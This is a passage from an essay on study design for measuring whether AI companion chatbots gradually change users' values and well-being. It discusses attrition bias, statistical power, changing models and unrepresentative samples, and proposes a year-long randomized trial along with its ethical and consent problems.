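Attrition can make people appear to have changed when they haven't. In the Character.AI panel by Zhang and colleagues, 37% of users returned after a year. Heavier users were less likely to return, as were users with higher well-being. If a typical user had a 37% chance of returning, the panel's estimates imply a chance of about 27% for an otherwise similar user whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher.

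Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second. This could have happened without a year of chatbot use making anyone less satisfied, if satisfied users were less likely to return. Suppose 50 users rate their lives at 6 and another 50 at 4, and none of them changes. If 10 of the satisfied users and 30 of the dissatisfied ones return, the average falls from 5.0 to 4.5. The panel's average for chatbot use may have fallen for the same reason, because heavy users were more likely to be missing from the second survey.

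Zhang and colleagues mainly compared people who had started with similar scores, which avoids this mistake but not every bias. The panel would understate the harm if the missing heavy users were those who had become most absorbed, and overstate it if they had thrived and had no time for surveys.

To reduce such bias, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and includes it in the main analysis. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not the outcomes being studied. The researchers used the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific, the recruitment website. But people who do hundreds of online tasks may also spend more time alone at home, in which case the correction could add its own bias.

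The people most at risk may also be the hardest to keep in a study. Suh, Hadley and Saha followed up Microsoft's five-week study a year later and reached 114 of its 149 participants (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, 2026). Those who didn't return were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

### Short trials, changing models and missing teenagers

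Slow change is hard to detect in a short trial. Suppose a companion shifts a value by 0.02 points a week on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. After four weeks the shift would be 0.08 points, and a trial would need about 5,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. After a year at that rate, it would be just over one point, and 33 people in each group would be enough. The four-week trials are therefore weak evidence against slow change in values.

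A long follow-up doesn't solve this problem if the period of use was short. Suh and colleagues assigned people to confide in an AI for five weeks and, a year later, found no detectable difference between them and people who had used the internet and AI as usual. This makes a large, lasting effect of those five weeks unlikely, but with groups of 69 and 45 people, the comparison could easily have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. The researchers also warn of a "drift" towards emotional use, but they acknowledge that they can't show anyone drifted, because they asked what people used AI for only at the follow-up.

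The chatbots were changing as well. Suh and colleagues ran their follow-up in August 2025, the month OpenAI introduced GPT-5, and say they can't separate changes in people from changes in the systems. Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's record of updates. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by running their own copy of an open model, but participants in a year-long study might abandon such a model for newer ones.

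All three groups recruited adults through Prolific, where people take part in studies for money. Payment can keep people chatting after they would otherwise have lost interest, and experienced survey-takers may differ from other users. Only three of the 114 people in the follow-up by Suh and colleagues were under 26. There is even less evidence on minors, although most American teenagers have tried an AI companion. Teenagers' values change a lot in a year even without AI companions, so a study of them would depend even more on a good comparison group.

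### A study that could measure the whole change

A better study would begin with several thousand adults who don't yet use a companion. Researchers would randomly offer some of them a warm companion, some a plainer assistant built on the same model, and the rest neither. They would follow everyone for at least a year.

Before learning which group they were in, participants would fill in a value inventory and rate short descriptions of other people's social lives. They would rate the same descriptions again at the end, and any difference in the ratings would suggest that their standards had changed. They would also say which changes in themselves they would welcome or regret, using concrete cases such as telling an AI important news before telling a friend. During the year, the researchers would record how often participants saw people and whom they confided in.

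At the end, the researchers would write a factual account of how each person had changed. Raters who didn't know which group the person was in would judge the changes by the standards that person had set at the start. Participants would then read the account beside their old answers and judge the changes themselves. Before doing so, a random half of the companion users would learn how developers had designed the companion to behave, to test whether knowing this made them less likely to approve of how they had changed.

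| | Final self approves | Final self disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable by the starting standards | Both selves endorse the change | The person regrets a change they had expected to accept |
| Unacceptable by the starting standards | The person has come to approve of what they would have rejected | Both selves reject the change |

People also change without chatbots, so the groups have to be compared. Suppose 12% of those offered nothing come to approve of a change they would have rejected at the start, compared with 20% of those offered the warm companion. The offer would have raised the share by eight percentage points. If people in the companion group approved of nearly all the additional changes both at the start and at the end, there would be less reason to worry about stepwise acceptance. If they approved of most of them only at the end, the trial would show that the companion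 had made people's later standards conflict with their earlier ones, but not which standards were better.

Such a study would have practical problems. Many people in the comparison group would start using chatbots on their own, making the groups more alike. Participants might also misjudge at the start what they could accept. And asking about values can itself change the answers, as Rahman and colleagues note. If Ruth writes in January that she would hate to lose touch with her sister, writing it may lead her to call her sister more often. Researchers could leave these questions out for a random half of participants and check whether that half behaved differently.

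The ethical limits are stricter. Researchers should not assign teenagers or very isolated people to spend a year using a product that may harm them. Among teenagers who already use companions, researchers could test changes likely to protect them, such as making the companion less flattering. Kirk and colleagues put a button for reporting harm in every conversation and gave participants advice every week, but a year-long trial would also need independent monitors with the power to stop it. Participants should be able to keep the companion afterwards or give it up gradually, since losing it suddenly could hurt them.

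Consent is harder to protect. Ruth would agree to take part in January, but her right to leave the study would help her less if the companion had made her want to stay. Someone independent of the researchers could show her her January answers every few months and ask whether she still wanted to continue. But these reminders might slow the change the researchers were trying to measure.
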